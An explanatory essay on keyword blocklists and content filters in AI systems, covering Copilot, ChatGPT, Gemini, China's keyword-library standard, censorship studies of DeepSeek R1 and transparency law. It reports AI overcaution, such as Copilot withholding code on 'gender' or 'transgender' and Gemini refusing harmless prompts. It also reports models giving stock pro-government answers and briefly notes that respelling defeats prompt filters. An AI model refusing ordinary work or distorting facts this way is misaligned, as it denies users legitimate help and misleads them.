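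### Copilot's coded list

GitHub launched Copilot in 2021, using an OpenAI model called Codex. OpenAI's researchers already knew that people could prompt the model to produce racist and denigrating comments inside programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports the problem and suggests filtering Codex's output as one remedy.

Copilot came with a blocklist of 1,170 words, according to *Banned*, NYU's summary of research by its computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt. GitHub had stored the list as hashes, which are codes that a program calculates from each word. Nobody can simply run the calculation backwards, but anyone who knows the method can hash a likely word and check whether the result is on the list. Hashing therefore hides a list from casual readers but gives little protection to single dictionary words.

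Besides offensive terms, the researchers found "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" on Copilot's blocklist. The list applied both to what programmers typed and to what Copilot suggested. A programmer writing a menu of countries, or software for a library or an election, could have lost suggestions even though the code had nothing to do with abuse.

Dolan-Gavitt called the method "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to save GitHub embarrassment. He suspected that companies wanted to avoid becoming the subject of the next viral post about AI going wrong. That motive would explain why the list included words that are nearly always harmless. An embarrassing suggestion about Israel would hurt GitHub much more than a missing suggestion would hurt the programmer.

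Microsoft later blocked a nickname that was merely rude about the company. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word "Microslop"* reports that people could not post it on the official Copilot server on Discord, a chat platform. The block was brief and applied to people's messages, not to a model's answers. Users noticed the block because their posts failed, but a programmer who gets no suggestion from Copilot may assume it has none.

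### Gender, sex and "trans_"

In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a later discussion on GitHub's own site, a programmer wrote that Copilot shut down on most files in which the words "gender" or "sex" came up often. The programmer reported this as a bug because GitHub had not documented it. A commenter from the fashion industry replied that age and gender were basic categories in their data and had nothing to do with politics.

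Other users reported similar trouble in school and hospital systems. One said that Copilot stopped at variable names beginning with "trans_", a common abbreviation for "transaction". If so, the software may have treated the underscore as the end of a word. Another said that suggestions disappeared after the letters "ass" and came back as they typed more of "assert", a standard programming command. These are individual reports, and none of the users had seen the list they blamed.

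*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, by zibowangkangyu, describes a more careful test. A developer made a table of figures for five Canadian cities, then began writing functions to look up each column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education. In the functions for the percentages of immigrants and transgender people, it stopped at three points each, always just before the word "immigrant" or "transgender" should have appeared. The developer had to type those parts by hand.

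To test whether Copilot failed because its training data had less code about these subjects, the developer tried a column for the percentage of data scientists. Canadian censuses do not ask about this, but Copilot completed the function. If it had failed on two of the seven functions at random, the chance of its failing on exactly these two would have been 1 in 21. That is suggestive for such a small test, but repeating it with other words and tables would make the evidence much stronger.

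The test also hints at the kind of filter Copilot used. Both words were in the table from the start, yet Copilot still completed the other functions. If the table was part of the prompt, a filter that refused every prompt containing these words would have blocked those functions too. The result fits better with a filter that checked the suggested text or penalized the words. The report about "assert", however, suggests that Copilot checked what the user had typed, so it may have used more than one method.

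Some users generated code about sex, gender and sexual orientation without trouble. Users disagreed about the problem partly because some confused inline suggestions with Copilot Chat, a separate feature that gives written replies to typed requests. One person got a script from Chat to sort contacts by gender, but that isn't evidence that inline suggestions worked. Users may also have had different versions or settings.

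GitHub said on its Copilot web page that filters block offensive language in prompts and avoid suggestions in "sensitive contexts". Gender could be such a context, but GitHub did not say so there. GitHub's current application card describes filters that block harmful or offensive content and insecure code. It doesn't name any words or state whether the 2021 list is still in use, and GitHub may have dropped or changed the list since then. The published examples from 2021 do not include "gender" or "sex", so the later failures can't be confidently traced to that list.

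The application card warns users about biased, insecure and inaccurate suggestions, but its list of limitations leaves out suggestions that the filter withholds by mistake. It tells users to review suggestions before accepting them, but users can't review the ones the filter has withheld.

### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

On 26 November 2024, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT would not say "David Mayer". Other users soon found more names it would not say. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

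ChatGPT would begin an answer, stop partway, erase what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes tests in which typing one of the names anywhere in a conversation led to an error and ended the chat. Reporters and users also tried related names and other ways of reaching the model:

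| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "David Mayer" in a prompt | Error |
| "David Mayer" with its letters reversed, for ChatGPT to read backwards | Error |
| "David de Rothschild" | Normal answer |
| Other writers cited in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI | Normal answer |
| Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation | Normal answer |
| The six names through OpenAI's service for developers | Normal answer |

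The test with reversed letters suggests that the software checked the answer, since the prompt did not contain the name in its usual form. The last test shows that the fault was not in the model. Willison (2024) explains in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who connected their own programs to OpenAI's models could still get answers about all six people.

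Two of the six had publicly complained about false statements from ChatGPT. It had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, was found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged, according to Fortune (2023). Turley, a law professor, wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

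Benj Edwards, who covered the story for Ars Technica, traced the filter to April 2023. In a comment on Techdirt's article, he said that OpenAI had created it after a settlement with Hood, to prevent ChatGPT from inventing claims about people. Techdirt's writer considered this partly speculation. The explanation fits Hood well, and Techdirt's writer had known about the block on his name before the others were discovered. But it does not explain how OpenAI chose the other names. The filter did not block Walters's name, although he had sued. It did block the name of Turley, who had not sued and who told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

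Some of the people may have asked OpenAI to restrict information about them, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters. The article noted that Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority and that Zittrain had often spoken about the "right to be forgotten", a person's right to have some information about them removed. There is no direct evidence that either man made such a request. Online theories about David Mayer centred on the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied making one, according to ZME Science.

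OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Deccan Herald reported that the company declined to discuss individual cases further. By 3 December, a week after the Reddit post, OpenAI had fixed that name. Entrepreneur then tested all six names and still got errors for the other five.

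Blocking a name is a crude way to prevent defamation. It stops the false claim that Hood took part in bribery, but also the true statement that he exposed it. It affects everyone who shares the name and anyone who wants to read about their work. It also doesn't remove any false association the model has learned, which could still appear in other companies' products that use the same model. A more precise filter would look for the name together with the false claim, though it would miss new false claims about the same person.

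### Complaints about Gemini in 2026

Users have recently made similar complaints about Google's Gemini, but no one has produced a word list. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that an update to the app in late August made Gemini refuse harmless fiction, role-play and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Gemini called the Markdown question a security risk. Users on Google's support forums thought the filter was reacting to single words. Google's release notes mentioned only improvements from its models.

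According to the article, the app's average rating also fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. That suggests widespread annoyance, but people could have disliked other parts of the update. The article cites a tester's report as evidence that the filters still let explicit images through, but the tester posted it on 9 August, before the update, so it can't show how well the stricter filters work.

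In another case, Gemini refused to answer a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a football match. Isackson (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, considered the question innocent and treated the refusal as a sign of hidden control over what users may discuss. A word list, a guardrail or the model's own training could have caused the refusal, and we can't tell which from a single case.

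Changing one word at a time, as the Copilot tester did, would narrow down the cause, but it would not prove that Google uses a list. A trained classifier can also react strongly to one word, as Perspective did to "ass". The evidence of a list is stronger for Copilot and ChatGPT. Researchers found Copilot's list. The names blocked in ChatGPT worked outside the app, and OpenAI admitted that a tool had wrongly flagged one of them.

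## What happens when a government specifies the list?

Under China's national standard for generative AI, companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding prohibited content, but they choose the words themselves. The library has to cover political offences, such as harming the national image, along with pornography and discrimination. Researchers have found that Chinese models refuse or evade many political questions, though most of the evidence points to post-training as the cause, not keyword filters. State-controlled media also influence models made in other countries, because those models learn from the same web. In the United States, a 2025 order against "woke AI" limits which models federal agencies may buy but sets no rules for training data.

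### What the Chinese standard requires

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public, and mainly targets services that could shape public opinion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

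The standard lists 31 risks, and the keyword library should cover 17 of them. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subverting the state, separatism, extremism, pornography, "false and harmful information" and harming the national image. Each of the eight needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, including discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health, and each needs at least 100. The standard doesn't name sexual orientation, though a category for other discrimination could include it.

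These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so a company can divide the remaining 7,500 as it likes. A library with 900 entries on discrimination and 9,100 on socialist core values would qualify.

Companies should update the library at least once a week. For models that run on a user's device, companies must check answers with keywords or similar technology and update the library regularly when the device is online.

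A company must check a random sample of a source before collecting data from it, and again after collection. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use the source. A source can be a single website or an entire public dataset, so if 6% of a site's content is prohibited, the company can't use the other 94% either.

Reviewers may use keyword matching for this check, and could then reject a harmless source. The Shutterstock list removed about 7.6% of C4's pages. A reviewer who treated every match as prohibited content would have to reject the whole unfiltered corpus.

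Companies must also filter all the data they keep, using keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods. An appendix then sets out tests for the data and the finished model:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
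| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test guards against overblocking. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health, so a company can't pass by refusing everything about them. But a model could pass by reciting the official position. There is also no equivalent test for training data, so a company can delete many harmless pages along with the prohibited ones and still pass.

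### Who writes the words

CSET's translation of the standard contains no list of keywords, because each company has to build its own. The organisations that drafted the standard included companies that have to build these lists, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The categories are vague. "Harming the national image", for example, might cover a report on a badly handled flood. A company that lists too few words risks trouble with the regulator, which is probably worse for it than losing some text and annoying some users by listing too many. Companies therefore have a reason to block more than the government has asked them to.

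A separate standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data took effect on the same day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, it also calls for at least 10,000 keywords, which should help find copyright and other intellectual property violations as well as security risks. Companies must label every item of data with details such as its web address or the dataset it came from. These labels would make it easier to trace a prohibited page and drop its source. A company could also use them to see which sites its filter removes the most from, but only if it kept records of what it removed.

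### What "recommended" means in practice

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies aren't legally required to follow. The keyword numbers and most of the pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". But a company that ignored them would still have to satisfy a regulator.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration before a company releases a service that could influence public opinion. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this process in 2024. The standard says it supports registration and testing, so following it is probably the easiest way to show that a service complies.

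The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also checks services after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that Baichuan, an AI company, had stopped using questionable data sources and had set strict rules for collecting web pages. This suggests that enforcement affects training data. The regulator also reported that other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

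Regulators may ask for more than the standard's minimums of 2,000 test questions and 500 prompts that a model must refuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts to refuse. About half of those prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In its introduction, however, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

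### Refusals and omissions

All the Chinese models in the studies below came out before November 2025, so the results show how models behaved under earlier rules, not what the new standard has changed.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five foreign models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

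The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

Some models answered wrongly instead of refusing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. Two other Chinese models fell within the same range as the foreign ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist.

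Two other studies looked at DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it about 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, wrote 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. The results for DeepSeek differ enormously:

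| Study | What counted as censorship | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and Xu | A refusal | About 36% of answers |
| Qiu and colleagues | No reply at all | 1.9% of topics |
| Qiu and colleagues | An answer with none of the topic's words | About 11% of topics |
| Naseh and colleagues | A refusal or a stock pro-government answer | Over 90% in 86 of 96 categories |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement and got the answer that Taiwan had always been part of China. They counted this answer as censorship, but it would pass Qiu and colleagues' test because it contains the word "Taiwan".

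The word test can also make the opposite mistake and flag a good answer that uses synonyms. Qiu and colleagues found no such cases among 20 topics unrelated to China, but 20 is too few to rule them out. Even if 11% of answers to ordinary topics failed the test, a sample of 20 would have about a one in ten chance of containing no failures.

In Naseh and colleagues' main collection of 10,030 censored prompts, 97% of R1's responses were stock answers and 3% were refusals. A rule that penalises both forbidden content and too many refusals would encourage this pattern. However, R1 predates the standard, and the researchers did not test why DeepSeek trained it this way.

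Models made outside China also censor. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models most often refused questions about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries.

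The researchers also looked for omissions, such as leaving out a crime that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's chatbot rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but omitted more about them. This evidence is weak because the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China, and because Baidu's chatbot wrote shorter answers, which leave out more on any subject.

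### Filters or training

An error message or an identical refusal to many different questions suggests that separate software blocked the answer. A refusal in varied wording suggests that the model learned to refuse. Noels and colleagues used this distinction and found errors only from DeepSeek and Gemini. The Russian models often gave identical refusals, and Baidu's chatbot did so rarely. All the models also generated refusals themselves, though some of these were harmless. For example, Gemini's answer about Michael Collins counted as a refusal because it pointed out that an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut shared the name.

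An outside filter can't explain most of R1's behaviour. Naseh and colleagues report that the censorship persists when people download R1 and run it on their own computers. In Qiu and colleagues' test, which used DeepSeek's servers, only four of the 646 topics produced an explicit blocking error and eight produced a blank reply.

Missing training data doesn't explain most of R1's censorship either. For the 11% of topics where R1's answer avoided the topic's words, its reasoning included them. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, gave censored answers to only 13% of the 10,030 prompts. This exaggerates the gap between the models, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored. But V3 gave substantive answers to most of them, so DeepSeek had not filtered these subjects out of its pretraining data as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology.

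Post-training can produce the same behaviour with very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests barely fell. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. A company that wants a model to avoid a topic therefore has little need to remove it from billions of pages of training text.

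Keyword filters may still have removed some political knowledge from Chinese models. The answer describing Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist could come from a gap in the training data, but models also invent facts for other reasons. None of these studies compares Chinese models trained with and without a keyword library, so the amount of harmless text that the libraries remove is unknown.

### State-shaped text in other countries' models

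A government can also influence a model without regulating its developer. It can delete web pages before anyone collects them, and it can publish so much of its own text that the text ends up in everyone's training data.

Ahmed and Knockel (2024) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship law and found 325 of them, according to Lantern, a digest of censorship research. This count doesn't measure how much of the archive's text comes from those sites.

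A later study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), examined what happens when a model learns from text that has survived censorship. It compared seven American models' answers to the same prompts in Simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Answers in Simplified Chinese were more neutral, less opinionated and more like censored text. Censorship could explain this, but so could other differences between how people write in those places.

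Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

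Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore miss most of the copied text.

The researchers tested the effect by further training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or ordinary web pages. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

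This experiment is good evidence that adding state text can change a model's answers. It didn't test the effect of deleting critical text, which is what a blocklist does.

Commercial models behave similarly. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. The raters found no difference for questions that weren't about China. Waight and colleagues then tested models on 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

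The results for commercial models are correlations, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, but the pattern has lasted. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same relationship for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

The influence could be greatest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China's government tightly controls. A developer who removed all of it would shrink an already small collection.

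### Whether alignment research helps censors

Alignment methods are techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods work equally well for a censor, because nothing in them determines whose intentions the system follows. The same filter can remove bomb-making instructions or an account of a massacre.

They consider filtering pretraining data the hardest method to misuse, since it requires enormous computing power and access to the whole training process. It is also the most thorough, because a model can't repeat a fact it has never seen unless someone supplies it later. Keywords are enough to remove text about a particular event, while classifiers can remove text expressing a whole viewpoint.

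Since every filter suppresses something, Ball and Hackemann define misuse narrowly. A use qualifies if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as free expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. By this definition, removing criticism of the Communist Party is misuse, but removing racist abuse usually isn't, even though one Chinese keyword library may do both. The definition is less helpful in disputed cases, such as where hate speech begins. The second criterion could also cover much ordinary corporate secrecy, including GitHub's hidden list for Copilot.

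Governments can censor AI without alignment research by banning foreign models, as China has done. They also have little need of it for word lists, since Chinese messaging services were filtering keywords long before ChatGPT appeared. Alignment research may help them more with newer methods. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter to keep dangerous biology out of a model, and a government could apply the same technique to political history.

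Better filters could also make censorship easier. A crude list removes useful text, which makes the model worse. A more precise filter, able to spare medical pages and gay magazines, could also remove criticism of a government while leaving everything else intact. Accuracy alone therefore won't make a filter fair, though this isn't a good reason to keep crude filters, since their mistakes harm people now.

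Ball and Hackemann partly accept another possible objection, that the law already prevents misuse in democracies, and point to the European Union's AI Act. But such laws work only if a government is willing and able to enforce them, and the US Constitution may protect a company that deliberately slants its own model.

A more radical reply is that developers should stop restricting what adults can ask for, just as Microsoft doesn't inspect what people write in Word. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unrestricted models could help criminals and have been linked to suicides. They recommend independent audits, better tests for censorship, public education and competition between models. Competition will help least in countries that block foreign models, although people there arguably have the greatest need for it.

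### Federal pressure in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma that models must not favour.

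New federal contracts must include these principles. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of withdrawing the model. Companies that don't sell to the government are unaffected, whereas China's rules determine whether a company can offer a service to the public at all.

The order doesn't regulate training data directly. It contains no keyword list and doesn't limit what a corpus may include. A developer who filtered training text to give a model a partisan slant might break the neutrality principle, but an agency would have trouble detecting this. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement with documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results, which may not include any information about the pages a filter removed.

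A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could reach further. In July 2026, the agency asked for public comments on a policy about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions." In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with a report that Meta's Oversight Board published the same month. The report found that language models were censoring criticism of governments that restrict free expression.

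## Who can inspect, contest or correct a list?

Anyone can read the Shutterstock list, and researchers can study the pages it removed from C4. Outsiders can't do either with the filters for most commercial models, because the developers describe them in a sentence or two, if at all. European law now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but the only filtering it has to cover is the removal of illegal content, and only in general terms. Nobody notifies people when a list removes their pages. A developer could still find many of a list's mistakes by having people read a few hundred pages, and researchers have already tried nearly every step of such an audit.

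### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier collected 55 technical reports, mostly through public rankings of language models, and searched them for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate". They identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data, and some models use more than one.

| Method | What developers do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted sources | Train only on collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
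| Seeding | Choose pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble good text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that scores as toxic | Qwen, Dolma |
| Rules | Remove text with listed words or other warning signs | C4, Falcon, Gemma |
| Address list | Reject listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or write examples | ROOTS, LaMDA |
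| Safety policy | Apply the company's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Few developers published the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer. The makers of early models such as BERT did not filter for harm. Some later teams published their methods and data, but most of the recent reports contain only generic statements. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers", which may or may not include a word list. The choice of reports may explain part of this trend, since the researchers took many older models from academic language tests and newer ones from rankings that include commercial chatbots.

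Soldaini and colleagues found no mention of filtering for ten models or model families, but GPT-4 doesn't belong in that group, because OpenAI removed erotic text from its pretraining data partly with a word list. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions this "lexicon-based approach" in its system card, a document about the model's risks. The use of a word list is one of the few facts OpenAI disclosed about that data. In the same documents, Soldaini and colleagues found nothing about the size of the corpus, quality filtering or the removal of duplicates.

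OpenAI warns in a footnote to the system card that a classifier might pass a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but flag one with queer characters. It did not say how often its own filters made this mistake.

Two more of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, were made by training existing models further, so their developers had no pretraining corpus to filter. That leaves seven, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

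*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) uses the term "blackbox filtering" for methods whose criteria developers don't disclose, and reports that most proprietary companies use them. Meta, for instance, filters by its own safety standards, and Google by its own policies. Companies may also write little about pretraining filters because they rely on them less. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI says most of its effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context.

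### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open model, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must fill in.

The "Removal of illegal content" box on the form deals with filters, and the instructions give blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. A company has to describe its measures only in general terms and need not disclose trade secrets or details of its internal practices. An answer such as "We used keyword lists and classifiers to remove illegal material" might well be enough.

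The box covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Most of what the Shutterstock list removes is legal, so a company could use that list and leave it out of the summary. The instructions also exclude choices developers make to improve a model's abilities, which probably include most quality filters.

Other parts of the form could reveal more. A company must name the large public datasets it used, and a reader who sees C4 there can look up its word filter. If the company used only part of a dataset, it must explain in general terms how it chose that part. A word filter arguably counts as a way of choosing, though the Commission doesn't say so. But companies report the amount of text only after processing, and in one of three broad ranges. C4 falls in the same range, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, with or without its word list.

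Companies must also list the websites that supplied the most text, up to the top 10% of those they scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer. The editors of a magazine such as *Têtu*, whose pages the Toulouse list labels as adult, could look for their site among those named. If it were missing, they wouldn't know whether a filter had removed it, the company had never visited it, or it had supplied too little text to be listed. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies answer when people with a legitimate interest ask whether they used material from an unlisted site. It designed this recommendation mainly for copyright holders. The editors could learn this way that a company hadn't used their site, but not why.

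The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. Under the summary rule, however, regulators check whether a company has filled in the form properly, so a company could describe a bad word list accurately and still comply.

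Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

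Blankvoort and colleagues scored the documents on up to 242 points, 17 of them about data processing. Apertus and Bria got full marks on data processing. The form that developers complete requires only a general description, so a company could get full marks on that part without revealing any blocked words.

California's AB 2013, signed in 2024, is broader. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data that covers whether they cleaned, processed or modified it, and why. That includes filtering out lawful text. But the law doesn't require developers to publish the blocked words, so a developer could write that it removed offensive material to make the model safer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. A company might mention a filter for text about biological weapons in the safety framework these laws require,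 but it would have little reason to mention a profanity list.

### How companies score on openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Three of these cover the methods a company uses to process data, the purpose of each method, and how the company carries it out. A good answer to the third might include the name of a word list. None of the three indicators covers whose text the filters remove.

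The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share no information about the data behind their models.

Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators and made several of them harder, so the fall in the average doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

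The total score is only a rough guide to how openly a company describes its filters. Companies scored poorly on disclosing where their data comes from and what it contains, which the index scores separately from how they process it. Releasing a model doesn't guarantee openness about data. DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download their models but scored only 32 and 26. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on the group of indicators that includes data, perhaps because business customers can insist on answers.

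### Reasons for keeping a list secret

If people know which words a filter blocks in prompts or answers, they can respell them to get past it. Keeping the list secret offers little protection, because outsiders can still discover its entries. Users found the six names blocked in ChatGPT by typing them, and researchers worked out entries on Copilot's coded list.

Outsiders can't test a training filter by trial and error, so secrecy would protect it better, but fewer people have a reason to get past one. Pornographic sites want visitors, and being in a training corpus doesn't bring them any. Someone who wants to plant propaganda or advertising in a model does have a reason, and a company that filters for this could sensibly keep the details secret. But a profanity list would rarely stop that person, since neither propaganda nor advertising needs obscene words.

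Companies can also argue that their filters are trade secrets. The Commission accepted this argument when it designed the EU form, and tried to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". That is reasonable for a quality filter, which can make a model noticeably better than its rivals. A profanity list has much less commercial value, since many developers use free ones and a competitor would learn almost nothing useful from seeing the entries. The company may be more harmed by embarrassment over odd entries, like those on Copilot's list.

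A list of slurs is unpleasant to read, especially for the people those slurs target. Developers could put it behind a warning. They could also publish the words as hashes, along with the hashing method, so that people could check whether a word is on the list without seeing the rest.

Restricting access to a list is easier to justify when the list covers a dangerous subject. The 6,178 terms in O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter might help someone find hazardous research. A company with such a list could show it to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

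The best argument for publishing ordinary word lists is that anyone can check them. Ramesh and colleagues found neutral terms for gender and sexual minorities on several lists without running a model or collecting web pages. Nobody can read a classifier this way, but people can test one if the developer gives them access, as Sap and colleagues tested Perspective. A public classifier is therefore easier to check than a private word list.

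To measure how much harmless text a public list removes, a researcher needs more than the list itself: the matching rule and the text before filtering are also required. Google published the code for building C4, but Dodge and colleagues note that running it costs thousands of dollars. They hosted finished copies of the corpus, which made it much easier to study.

### An audit with invented numbers

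Suppose a developer wants to know whether a word list removes more harmless pages about same-sex relationships than about other relationships. The results below are invented.

The developer starts by keeping every page the list removes, with a record of all the listed words on it. C4's code stops at the first match, but an audit needs every match, because deleting one entry won't restore a page that also contains another. Dodge and colleagues preserved the text removed from C4 by hosting the corpus with and without the blocklist filter. The compressed versions take up 305 gigabytes with the filter and 380 without it, so storing the difference takes only about 75 gigabytes.

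Next, the developer draws a random sample of 400 pages on each subject from the unfiltered corpus. Reading only removed pages, as Dodge and colleagues did, can't show what share of all harmless pages the list removes. The developer should find pages on each subject using words that aren't on the list, because searching for listed words would favor pages the list removes. Taking at most one page per website keeps a single site from dominating the result.

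The list turns out to have removed 120 of the 400 pages about same-sex relationships and 32 of the 400 about other relationships. Both rates need error bars. If a share *p* of *n* pages was removed, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

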